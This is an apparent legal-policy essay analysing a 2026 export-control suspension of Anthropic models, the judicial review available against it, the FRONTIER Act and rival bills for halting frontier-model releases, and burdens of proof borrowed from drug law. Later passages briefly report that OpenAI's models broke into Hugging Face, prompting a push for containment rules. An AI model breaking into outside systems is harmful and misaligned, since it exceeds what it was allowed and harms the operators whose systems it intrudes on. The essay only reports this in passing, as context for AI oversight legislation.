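Section 4817 also expressly bars controls imposed under its authority from covering the "informational materials" that sanctions law protects, although the Harvard essay treats this limit as missing from the export regulations. Whether an AI model or its answers count as informational materials is unsettled.

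### Is using a hosted model an export?

Even a properly identified technology needs a licence only if someone exports it. Whether using a hosted model is an export depends on what the government thinks crosses the border.

The controlled item could be the weights, which Rozenshtein considers the clearest fit because they are the technology itself. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect foreign Anthropic employees who work with them, some of whom might be needed to fix the safeguards.

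The controlled technology could also be the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and an answer that helps someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. Rozenshtein finds this arguable. But Lutnick's letter restricted two whole models and did not identify any such answers or tools.

The broadest theory is that giving a foreigner access to a model is an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that chatbot users receive no such release because they see neither the weights nor the code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

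The government's best reply concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this with its models. If a rival can copy a model's abilities from enough of its answers, access starts to resemble a transfer. The essay counters with the example of object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

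In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover such use. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle doubt about what the law already covers. The critics still have the better reading of the regulations, which in most areas of administrative law would give them a good chance in court.

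### Why ordinary review did not apply

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) requires federal agencies to consult the public before making most rules, sets out how formal hearings work, and lets people ask a court to overturn an unlawful or arbitrary decision. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code (2021) exempts export control from nearly all of this. Export-control functions "shall not be subject to" the APA's sections on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review.

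The statute makes exceptions for civil penalties, which require notice and the opportunity for a hearing on the record, and for certain anti-boycott cases. Anthropic could thus have gained a right to a hearing by disobeying the letter, but it would have risked civil fines of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, for each violation. A wilful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

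Courts can still do some review, as the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022) shows. The Commerce Department had put a spinning mill in China's Xinjiang region on a list of foreign companies that generally cannot receive American exports, because it concluded that the mill used forced labour. The mill argued that the statute allowed listings for reasons such as terrorism and weapons proliferation, but not for human rights abuses. Since the APA did not apply, the judges could only ask whether the department had exceeded its legal powers (acted "ultra vires").

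That test is very hard to meet. The agency must have plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". An ordinary misreading of the statute is not enough. The court compared such a claim to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. It was also more deferential because the case involved national security and foreign policy. The mill lost its bid for a preliminary injunction.

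The ruling would have weakened the best arguments against the June letter. The arguments about the mismatch with 744.22 and the meaning of "release" both concern Commerce's own regulations, and the D.C. Circuit doubted that an agency's breach of its own rules can support an ultra vires claim. The argument from section 4817 is stronger, because Congress wrote the notice and comment requirement into the statute. But the government could rely on a catch-all clause that lets the secretary take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the law, unless another law prohibits it. The judges read that clause broadly in the mill's case. They also rejected the mill's argument from a pending bill, because Congress may simply want to resolve a dispute. An argument from the Remote Access Security Act has the same weakness.

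Constitutional claims are separate from the export order. In a separate dispute over the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, a federal judge found the government's measures "illegal and baseless" in August, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

### The missing procedure, and the official defence

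| Step | What happened in June | Did the law clearly require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | The order applied at once | No |
| Public comment | None | Probably, for a control under section 4817 |
| Stated reasons | Lutnick named a risk but gave no specific facts; officials described the evidence orally | No |
| Hearing | None | Only before a civil penalty |
| Interagency review | None | Disputed |
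| Published criteria for lifting the order | None | No |

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the process before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. S&P Global reports that Representative Pramila Jayapal asked him about a news story that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. Kessler would not confirm or deny the story, but said the order was not based on a phone call and attributed it to "our evaluation of the risks". When pressed on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

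Kessler also confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review and argued that it did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS does not need their formal approval for an "is informed" letter. This fairly describes how BIS normally uses such letters, but it does not resolve the House members' question about section 4817, which requires an interagency process for identifying the technology in the first place. Kessler expected more rules on frontier models eventually, but did not think that more regulation "equates to more national security".

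Democrats on the committee objected to the government making policy by private letter. The libertarian Cato Institute made a similar argument based on the rule of law. It argued that people should know the rules that bind them in time to comply, and that officials should act only with clear authority and treat like cases alike. In Cato's view, the order met none of these standards. The public learned of it from Anthropic, hardly anyone had expected export law to be used this way, and other companies whose models are good at hacking received no such letter.

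The last complaint needs qualifying, because Anthropic was not the only company affected. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to approved partners at first, and OpenAI agreed. But OpenAI received a request, whereas Anthropic faced an order backed by prison sentences. An informal request is hardly better for anyone worried about unequal treatment, because it leaves outsiders even less to examine.

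The free-market R Street Institute argued that nationality controls cannot work for a hosted model, because users sign up with an email address, can disguise their location, and can forward answers to anyone. It also argued that the controls contradicted the June executive order, which had disclaimed mandatory licensing ten days earlier, and warned that other countries would hesitate to depend on American models. The enforcement objection is sound against a ban that covers only foreigners, but it does not apply to what happened, because Anthropic closed the loopholes by switching the models off for everyone, which badly disrupted its customers.

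The government's best defense is the need for speed. If the Amazon report had described a serious weakness, a month of public comment would have given attackers time to exploit it. But an emergency only justifies postponing a hearing, not skipping it. The department could have sent Anthropic written reasons the next day and reviewed the order within a week. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. Several bills in Congress would replace such letters with a statutory process.

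### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but its customer Legion LegalTech sued. Legion, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, filed *Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. It claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order exceeded the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also invoked the protection for informational materials. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and planned to seek an injunction.

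A week later the order was no longer in effect. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion dropped the case once access returned. The firm represented Legion, so its criticism of the order is partly advocacy. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI without warning, evidence or process. The case ended without settling that question. BIS can send the same kind of letter again, and the next developer to receive one will know no more than Anthropic did about whether it is lawful.

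### The same letter and published weights

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, people would have had three days to download them before Lutnick's letter, and the letter could have restricted little. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's text of 15 C.F.R. 734.7, the export rules don't cover unclassified software or technology once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

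The Harvard essay suggests that this exception might have helped Anthropic even with a hosted model, because the public had wide access to it. That seems doubtful, because the hundreds of millions of people who could use Fable 5 had no way to pass on a copy.

A letter that arrives before publication is a harder case. Suppose that in the invented case BIS writes to the developer on 25 March, six days before the planned release. The weights are not yet exempt because they are unpublished, but the developer would argue that posting them makes them exempt. An older official guide in the Code of Federal Regulations, *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, supports this view. In it, the department advised a scientist that the rules do not cover technology "made public by the transaction in question". The government would answer that a developer cannot escape a licence requirement by doing what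 the requirement forbids. The guide concerned a journal article, and it is uncertain how a court would apply its reasoning to a frontier model.

The finding in the invented case is about biological weapons, so section 744.22 would be a poor basis for the letter. BIS's "is informed" powers that deal with weapons of mass destruction would fit better. BIS could also amend the exception, which already leaves some encryption software under control. The APA would not require public comment on the amendment, though section 4821 requires the president to notify two congressional committees in advance.

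Whichever reading is correct, the developer would have six days to choose between missing its release date and risking prosecution. It would probably wait, and the penalties would matter more than the doubtful legal basis, as they did for Anthropic.

It would also have much less to offer the government in return for its release. Anthropic satisfied the government with a filter on its own servers and promises to watch for misuse and report it, but neither works for published weights. An order like this, with no end date or published criteria, could keep the weights offline for far longer than 18 days.

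## How would the bills in the US Congress turn a finding into an order?

The FRONTIER Act is the most fully worked out of the bills that would replace letters like Lutnick's. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The act would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a release on preliminary evidence. The secretary would then have to justify the order within 45 days and every 90 days after that. A competing draft by Anthropic would require the government to persuade a judge before it could stop a release.

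### From the evaluator to the secretary

Under the act, a "very large frontier developer" would have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A developer is very large if it and its affiliates have taken in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the past three years. The IVO would be able to see the developer's unredacted records, question its staff and examine its systems. It would report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months.

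The IVO judges whether the developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model that gives some help with biological weapons could therefore pass if its expected benefits in, say, medicine were large enough.

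Most adverse findings would remain advisory. If the IVO recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO then has 7 days to judge whether that response is adequate. The Under Secretary receives the IVO's opinion within 30 days of the original report, and the public gets a redacted version of the report. In the House text, the fines in section 5 apply to a developer that fails to reply, denies the IVO access or misleads the government, but not to one that openly rejects the advice. The Under Secretary's regulations could still make some corrections compulsory.

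A finding has more force if the IVO decides the model fails the benefit test in a way that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The IVO must then refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours, even if the developer promises to fix the problem. But the secretary has no deadline for responding, and the developer can publish the weights in the meantime. The secretary can also act without a referral.

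Section 5 does not require an IVO to assess each model before release, so a developer could finish a model and publish its weights between two scheduled reports. The bill reduces this gap by requiring an IVO to file an extra report within seven days if it concludes that a model's new capabilities have invalidated an earlier favourable finding, and by letting the Under Secretary demand an assessment at any time. Both measures depend on someone noticing the new model early enough. In the invented case, the report comes 30 days before release, which is more warning than the bill guarantees.

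The developer also chooses its own IVO and will probably prefer a lenient one. To counter this, the bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified turn out to fall short, unless the IVO had warned of the problem and the developer failed to act. In *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Lori Trahan's office, Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, praised the prospect of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". That accountability would come almost entirely from the threat of losing the licence, because the bill protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

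### What counts as imminent

The secretary's power depends on an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Suppose a novice would need a year to make a weapon with help from the published model. The developer would argue that no catastrophe is imminent. The Commerce Department would answer that only the risk must be imminent, and that the risk exists as soon as people can download the weights, even if the harm is a year away.

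The department's reading is better, because a rule that applied only once the attack itself was close would be useless for published weights. But on this reading "imminent" adds very little to "catastrophic", and judges are reluctant to treat a word in a statute as redundant.

The definition is also unclear about rival models. For weapons, it covers only assistance that is "not publicly available". If someone has already published equally capable weights, the developer could argue that the assistance is publicly available. However, a separate exclusion covers only information that people can get from "a source other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model, which suggests that rival models should not count. If the department won on that reading, it could keep one developer's weights offline after equally dangerous weights were public, when a bar is hardest to justify.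 The sponsors should state in the text whether assistance from rival models counts as publicly available.

### The first 45 days

The secretary starts with a provisional order, which requires a "preliminary determination" of imminent catastrophic risk but no technical assessment. Normally the secretary must first notify the developer and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the risk is too imminent for that, the secretary can issue the order immediately, explain the urgency in writing, and promptly offer the chance to fix the problem afterwards.

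The order takes effect when the developer receives it. It must describe the restrictions, the preliminary basis for them, the criteria for lifting them, and any corrective action that would remove the risk. In June, Anthropic received much less information than this.

The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and rule. The secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that it is supported by "adequate evidence", which the bill does not define. The hearing helps the developer find out what the government knows, but it is not independent, because the secretary may appoint the hearing officer and the official who issued the order also decides whether it was justified.

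To continue the restriction, the secretary must issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force. The final order requires a full written finding with facts and reasons. The finding must include an assessment that applies the secretary's published testing methods, but only if the secretary has published methods that bear on the question. The bill therefore gives the department a reason not to publish any.

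The provisional order ends after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. Suppose the act is in force and the developer in the invented case is large enough to need an IVO:

| Step | Latest time allowed | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| IVO reaches its finding | No deadline | 1 March 2027 |
| IVO refers it to the secretary | 72 hours later | 4 March |
| Developer receives the provisional order | No deadline (day 0) | 29 March |
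| Developer requests a hearing | Day 10 | 8 April |
| Secretary rules after the hearing | Day 40 | 8 May |
| Secretary issues a final order | Day 45 | 13 May |
| Final order lapses unless renewed | Day 135 | 11 August |
| First renewal lapses | Day 225 | 9 November |

The developer can shorten this by requesting a hearing early. If it does so on day 1, the secretary must rule by day 31, and the provisional order lapses by day 38 unless a final order has replaced it. If the developer doesn't request a hearing, the secretary can issue a final order as early as day 11.

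### When a court can step in

Until the secretary issues a final order, no court may review, suspend or set aside the provisional order on ordinary grounds, such as weak evidence or a misreading of the act. Before then, courts may hear only claims that the emergency powers or the secretary's authority under the act violate the Constitution. The government can therefore stop a developer for up to 45 days before a court may consider whether the order was reasonable. If the secretary lets the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, the developer never gets that review.

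The developer must wait the 45 days before it can sue, and it must file in the federal district court in Washington. The court has to set a schedule within 10 days and expedite the case, but it has no deadline for a ruling. The order remains in force unless the judge suspends it. If the developer sued on day 45 and the judge took six weeks to rule, the weights would have been offline for 87 days, and an appeal would add more time.

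A 45-day wait is defensible for an open-weight release, because an immediate stay of the order would let the developer publish the weights. The bill's secrecy is harder to defend. The secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders. Congress receives a copy of a provisional order within three days, but rivals, customers and researchers may learn of it only if the developer or a member of Congress tells them.

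### A delay that can become a bar

The scheme starts as a delay of at most 45 days, after which the developer may publish if the secretary does nothing more. If the secretary issues a final order, it bars publication for 90 days, and the secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time. Each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts, but the bill doesn't limit the number of renewals.

The developer can apply at any time for the secretary to lift the order, and the secretary must answer within 14 days. The secretary must lift it if the developer has met the stated criteria or if release would no longer pose an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that hosts its own model can often meet these conditions by adding a filter. A developer that wants to publish its model's weights despite a finding on biological weapons may have no mitigation to offer, and the bill expressly allows an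 order in that situation. The secretary could then renew the order every three months on much the same evidence until someone finds a mitigation that works.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office emphasises that each renewal requires a fresh finding. This protects developers from an order that officials have forgotten about. It also creates a serious risk for open weights, because the developer may release them if the secretary misses any deadline. In the invented case, if the department misses the 11 August renewal, the developer may publish on 12 August.

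The secretary could not easily repair that mistake. The secretary may issue a final order only if a provisional order is already in force, and may not issue another provisional order against the same release without materially different facts. A clerical error could therefore permanently end the government's power over a model, even if nobody disputes that the model is dangerous. The sponsors could fix this by letting the secretary restart the process once on the same facts if the weights are still unpublished.

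### How the orders fit open weights

Publishing weights counts as deployment, because the bill's definition includes making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The secretary can limit an order to particular channels of access. In the invented case, the order could forbid the developer from publishing the weights but let it launch a hosted service on 31 March as planned.

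Many developers offer a model on their own servers first and publish the weights later. The bill counts "releasing a model weight" as a "substantial modification" if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The developer then has to publish a new transparency report with its risk assessments and their results. But it may publish the report at the same time as the weights, which gives officials no time to act on it before the release.

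Unless it provides otherwise, an order also covers any model made by fine-tuning the original model, merging it with another, compressing its numbers (quantization) or removing some of them (pruning). It extends to later models trained substantially on the original's outputs (distillation).

An order binds only the developer, its affiliates, their successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. A hosting site that helps the developer publish after learning of the order would probably be bound. A stranger who downloaded the weights before the order and uploads an altered copy would probably not be, even though the order covers the altered model. The broad definition of covered models is therefore most useful before publication, while the developer still controls every copy.

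The penalties could deter even a rich company. They run up to $10 million per violation, each day counts as a separate violation, and a person who wilfully violates an order could face 10 years in prison. The attorney general can also ask the Washington court to enforce an order when someone is "about to" violate it. The government then does not have to prove irreparable harm, which an injunction usually requires. Acting before a violation matters because a company can publish a model's weights in an afternoon.

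### Smaller and foreign developers

The secretary can issue an order against any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must hire an IVO only if it exceeds both the revenue and the spending threshold. The thresholds are a poor fit for open-weight developers, because a company that gives its models away may earn little. A laboratory with $4 billion in spending and $200 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit, but it would not need an IVO.

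A large technology company's AI laboratory could not avoid the duty by giving its models away, because the test counts the whole group's revenue. The gap mainly concerns well-funded start-ups that specialise in open weights. In the statement from Lori Trahan's office, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the bill for focusing on a handful of companies and leaving everyone else alone. That is a good argument for sparing small companies paperwork, but their published weights can be as dangerous as a large company's.

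Commerce might not hear of an adverse finding at such a start-up. The annual audit checks whether the company follows its own framework, and the required quarterly risk summaries cover the company's internal use of its models. A bad result in a planned test does not meet the definition of a "critical safety incident". The government would have to rely on voluntary testing by CAISI, which the bill doesn't mention, or on an employee who speaks up.

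The computing threshold will become less effective as training methods improve, because developers will need less computing power to reach a given level of danger. Anthropic (2026) made the same point in its June policy framework and suggested that lawmakers might eventually need a threshold based on capabilities. The Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold by regulation but may not lower it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a specialised biology model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations would be outside the secretary's emergency power, whatever an evaluator found.

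It is unclear whether the bill covers people who modify published models. The bill counts the original training run toward a modified model's computing power, so on a literal reading, a three-person company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model could become a frontier developer. It would then have to publish transparency reports and could receive an emergency order. The sponsors may have meant to cover only companies that do the expensive training themselves, and the text should make that clear.

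The bill covers foreign companies that operate in "interstate or foreign commerce", which a Chinese laboratory with American customers arguably does. Enforcement is much harder, because a company with no staff or assets in the United States could ignore both the order and the fines. The Commerce Department might still have some effect through American hosting sites and cloud companies that work with the foreign developer, because they could be acting in concert with it. That would make the weights less convenient to get in the United States, but people could still download them from servers elsewhere. A fast statutory order would therefore not have kept Kimi K3's weights offline unless Moonshot had chosen to obey.

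### Should the government have to persuade a judge first?

In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for governments to have legal authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments". Anthropic was confidentially circulating a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only after showing a federal judge that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the draft and the reaction to it.

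Under the FRONTIER Act, the weights stay offline while the developer tries to overturn the order, whereas Anthropic's draft lets the developer publish until the government wins its case. In the invented example, Commerce would have from the referral on 4 March until 30 March to prepare its evidence, file a case and get a ruling.

That is possible because ordinary court rules let a federal judge grant a temporary restraining order within hours, for up to 14 days at first, and then hold a fuller hearing. For an open-weight release, a judge has good reason to preserve the status quo for two weeks. But the judge would also consider whether the government was likely to win, and disputed results from a trial with novices are hard to assess in a few days. If the IVO's report arrived on 29 March, the government would hardly have time to file in the right court.

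The advantage of going to court first is that a judge with no stake in the administration's relations with a company would see the evidence before the order took effect. The June suspension shows why a developer might want this, since a hearing before the same secretary would not have reassured Anthropic much. Anthropic also has an interest in making orders hard to obtain, because it is one of the companies the law would restrain.

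A waiting period of perhaps 30 days from the evaluator's referral, like the one in merger law, would remove the main weakness of Anthropic's approach for open weights. The government would still have to convince a judge.

The drafts also differ on evaluators and coverage. Anthropic's draft would not require evaluators to hold a licence, so the government could not threaten to revoke one. The framework Anthropic proposed in June would have had broader coverage than the IVO provisions of the FRONTIER Act. It would have applied to developers of models above 10²⁵ operations if they either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It would therefore have covered an open-weight laboratory with large costs and little income.

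Safety advocates called the October draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web. They objected that the draft would override some state laws. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Its reply does not address the requirement to go to court first, which matters more for open weights.

### The Senate talks and the "kill switch" bill

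In September, the Senate talks looked like the quickest route to a law. Majority Leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, were negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill the following week. Their draft combined a power to block unsafe models with a "duty of care", a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Under one option, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking such steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

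A duty of care would let the government act on an adverse finding without proving that a catastrophe is imminent. In the invented case, the government could ask the developer what reasonable steps it had taken in response to the novice trial, and having taken none would count against it. But asking for proof of those steps does not stop a release, so the duty would guard against an open-weight release only if the secretary could also order a pause.

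That power seems to have been the hardest part to agree on. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported a dispute over how far the bill should go a day after the hopeful report. Citing the Washington publication Punchbowl, *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, from the news service Newsquawk, attributed a later delay to disagreements with Anthropic. The company wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to block models by injunction. That objection fits Anthropic's October draft, in which a judge would make each decision.

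By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their "kill switch" bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm" (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). The department could also restrict a model without shutting it down (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

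A test based on capability is closer to what evaluators measure than one based on imminence. It could also cover many more models, because a system capable of catastrophic harm may still be safe behind good filters. For open-weight models, the power to restrict matters more than the shutdown switch.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Who must go to court | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | The developer, after a final order | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
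| Anthropic's draft | Imminent catastrophic risk | A federal judge | The Commerce Department, before any block | Presumably set by the judge |
| Senate draft | Unsafe models; possibly a breach of the duty of care | Probably the Commerce Department | In dispute | Not settled in public |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Capability for catastrophic harm | Department of Homeland Security | Probably the developer | No limit reported |

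### Objections to the FRONTIER Act, and the replies

Safety groups mostly welcomed the FRONTIER Act. In a press release of collected reactions from Lori Trahan's office, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", but added that it had flaws and would be hard to pass. The press release favours supporters, though several of them listed problems with the bill.

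The most common objection concerns state law. The act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on outside auditing, wanted those laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks, and IVO assessments would start later still. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, called it a "bold bet" to displace the state laws when the federal version might not survive review.

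The sponsors had already compromised on this. Their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed that draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill is narrower and leaves states free to protect minors, regulate how people use AI, and apply general laws that do not target developers. A short extension of the state laws would meet the remaining objection with few drawbacks.

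The lack of whistleblower protection is a more serious omission for adverse findings. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill creates a confidential channel for any member of the public to report safety incidents, but that an employee who uses it could still lose their job. The June draft protected whistleblowers across the whole industry. At a developer too small to need an IVO, an employee may be the only person able to tell the government about a dangerous model before its weights are public, so dropping that protection also weakens the emergency power.

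Developers may gain most from the clause that makes section 8 the "exclusive means" of restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No federal official, including the president, could use another law for that purpose unless that law expressly referred to section 8. The clause is a response to the June suspension, but it may not prevent another one. Secretary Lutnick based the suspension on the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models, and a future secretary could do the same. The developer would then have to convince a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason for the order.

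### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals was close to becoming law in the autumn of 2026. The FRONTIER Act, now H.R. 9925, was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam had pushed for the committee to amend and vote on the bill that month. He also wanted to add rules on containing models during tests, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026), published after the Hugging Face break-in. President Trump's opposition to regulation was another obstacle, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

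On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service, so the deadlines and powers in the July text may change. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs.

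## Who must prove what, and how much can an evaluation prove?

The FRONTIER Act would keep the weights offline while the secretary showed "adequate evidence" for an order, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the government to convince a judge first. The difference matters because evidence about dangerous capabilities is often mixed, as it was for Anthropic's September models.

### Who bears the burden under each design

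The developer and the government may disagree about the danger, whether a mitigation works, or whether a restriction should continue. A law can assign the burden of proof differently for each issue.

Under an advisory design, nobody has to prove anything before release. Someone who sues after being harmed bears the burden of proof, as does a state that accuses the developer of breaking its own safety framework.

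Under a delaying design, the government usually needs little evidence at first, because the evaluator's report is enough to start the delay. In merger law, the government must then take its case to court before the waiting period ends. Under a clinical hold, the company must answer every deficiency on the FDA's list.

Prohibitive designs vary most in who bears the burden of proof. An approval rule puts the whole burden on the developer, the FRONTIER Act divides it, and the ban in SB 1047 would have required the state to prove in court that the risk was unreasonable.

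| Rule | Who must prove the danger? | Who must prove that a mitigation works? | Who must justify continued restriction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Nobody before release | Nobody | There is no restriction |
| Waiting period | The government, before time runs out | Nobody, unless the parties negotiate | The government |
| Hold | The government, but only enough to start the hold | The developer | In practice, the developer must show why it should end |
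| Statutory ban | The state, if it sues | The state must show that the remaining risk is unreasonable | The state |
| Required approval | The developer must show safety | The developer | The developer, by applying again |
| FRONTIER Act order | The secretary | The developer, if it wants the order lifted early | The secretary, at each renewal |

For open-weight models, the burden of proof currently matters least in disputes over whether safeguards work. An evaluator can often fine-tune the model to show that a safeguard fails, so the developer will probably lose whoever bears the burden. The burden matters most when the question is whether the model is dangerous, because experts can disagree about the same results.

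### Drugs, pesticides and the opposite rule

American drug law puts the burden of proving safety on the applicant. Under *Refusal to approve an NDA*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, the FDA may refuse a new drug application (NDA) if tests show that the drug is unsafe, if the results "do not show" that it is safe, or if there is too little information to tell. Only the first ground requires evidence of danger. The FDA may also refuse an application that leaves out one of the company's own studies without explanation. An AI law could usefully copy that rule, because a developer can run many evaluations and submit only the ones that went well.

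Pesticide law is similar. Someone who wants to cancel a pesticide's registration must present their case first, but under *The Hearings*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, the "ultimate burden of persuasion" stays with whoever wants the pesticide on the market.

Unlike the drug and pesticide rules, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Burden of proof* requires the Drug Enforcement Administration to prove the grounds for denying, suspending or revoking a company's registration to handle certain chemicals used to make illegal drugs. If the biologists in the invented case were evenly divided, the developer could publish under this rule but not under the drug or pesticide rule.

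*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that states have an international duty to regulate AI, supports putting the burden of proof on developers. It draws on Judge Weeramantry's dissent when New Zealand tried to continue its *Nuclear Tests* case at the International Court of Justice. A party should have to show that its activity is safe if the damage may be irreversible and it holds most of the information. Both conditions largely apply to an open-weight release, although an outside evaluator may know more about weapons than the developer.

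The comparison with drugs fails on the conditions of use. The FDA assesses whether a drug is safe under the conditions on its proposed label. A developer can attach conditions to published weights but can't make an anonymous user follow them, so it would have to show that the model is safe for any use, including by people who retrain it. Nobody can literally prove that. A statute that puts the burden of proof on the developer therefore has to specify which harms and which attackers the developer must consider, or it will amount to a ban. In the United States, free-speech law may also shift the burden back to the government.

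### A burden that shifts after a first finding

The burden can also move during a dispute, as in the FDA's case against enrofloxacin, an antibiotic that Bayer sold for chickens and turkeys. In October 2000 the agency's veterinary centre proposed to withdraw approval because the drug was producing resistant *Campylobacter* bacteria, which could infect people.

According to the FDA's *Final Decision of the Commissioner*, the centre went first and needed only "a reasonable basis from which serious questions" about safety could be inferred. Lawyers call this a burden of production, which means bringing enough evidence to require an answer. Bayer then had the burden of persuading the commissioner that the drug was safe, and it failed to do so.

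The centre relied on new evidence that enrofloxacin was "not shown to be safe", a separate ground from proving that the drug was unsafe, which would have required stronger evidence. The main American drug statute, *P.L. 75–717* (1938), uses the same words for withdrawing other drugs. The commissioner also rejected Bayer's attempt to hold each study to a fixed checklist. The evidence as a whole had to be reliable enough for the centre's limited first task. An AI evaluator that combines a trial, a set of written questions and expert opinion would benefit from the same approach.

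The first showing can still be too weak to shift the burden of proof. In a 1974 case, the FDA had found residues of the hormone DES in meat and wanted the manufacturer to prove that DES implants for livestock were safe. According to ELR's case summary, *Hess Clark Div Rhodia Inc v. Food Drug Admin*, the court held that the agency had not sufficiently investigated how the residues related to safety, so the burden did not shift. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake by reporting a high score on virology questions without connecting it to anything a novice could do.

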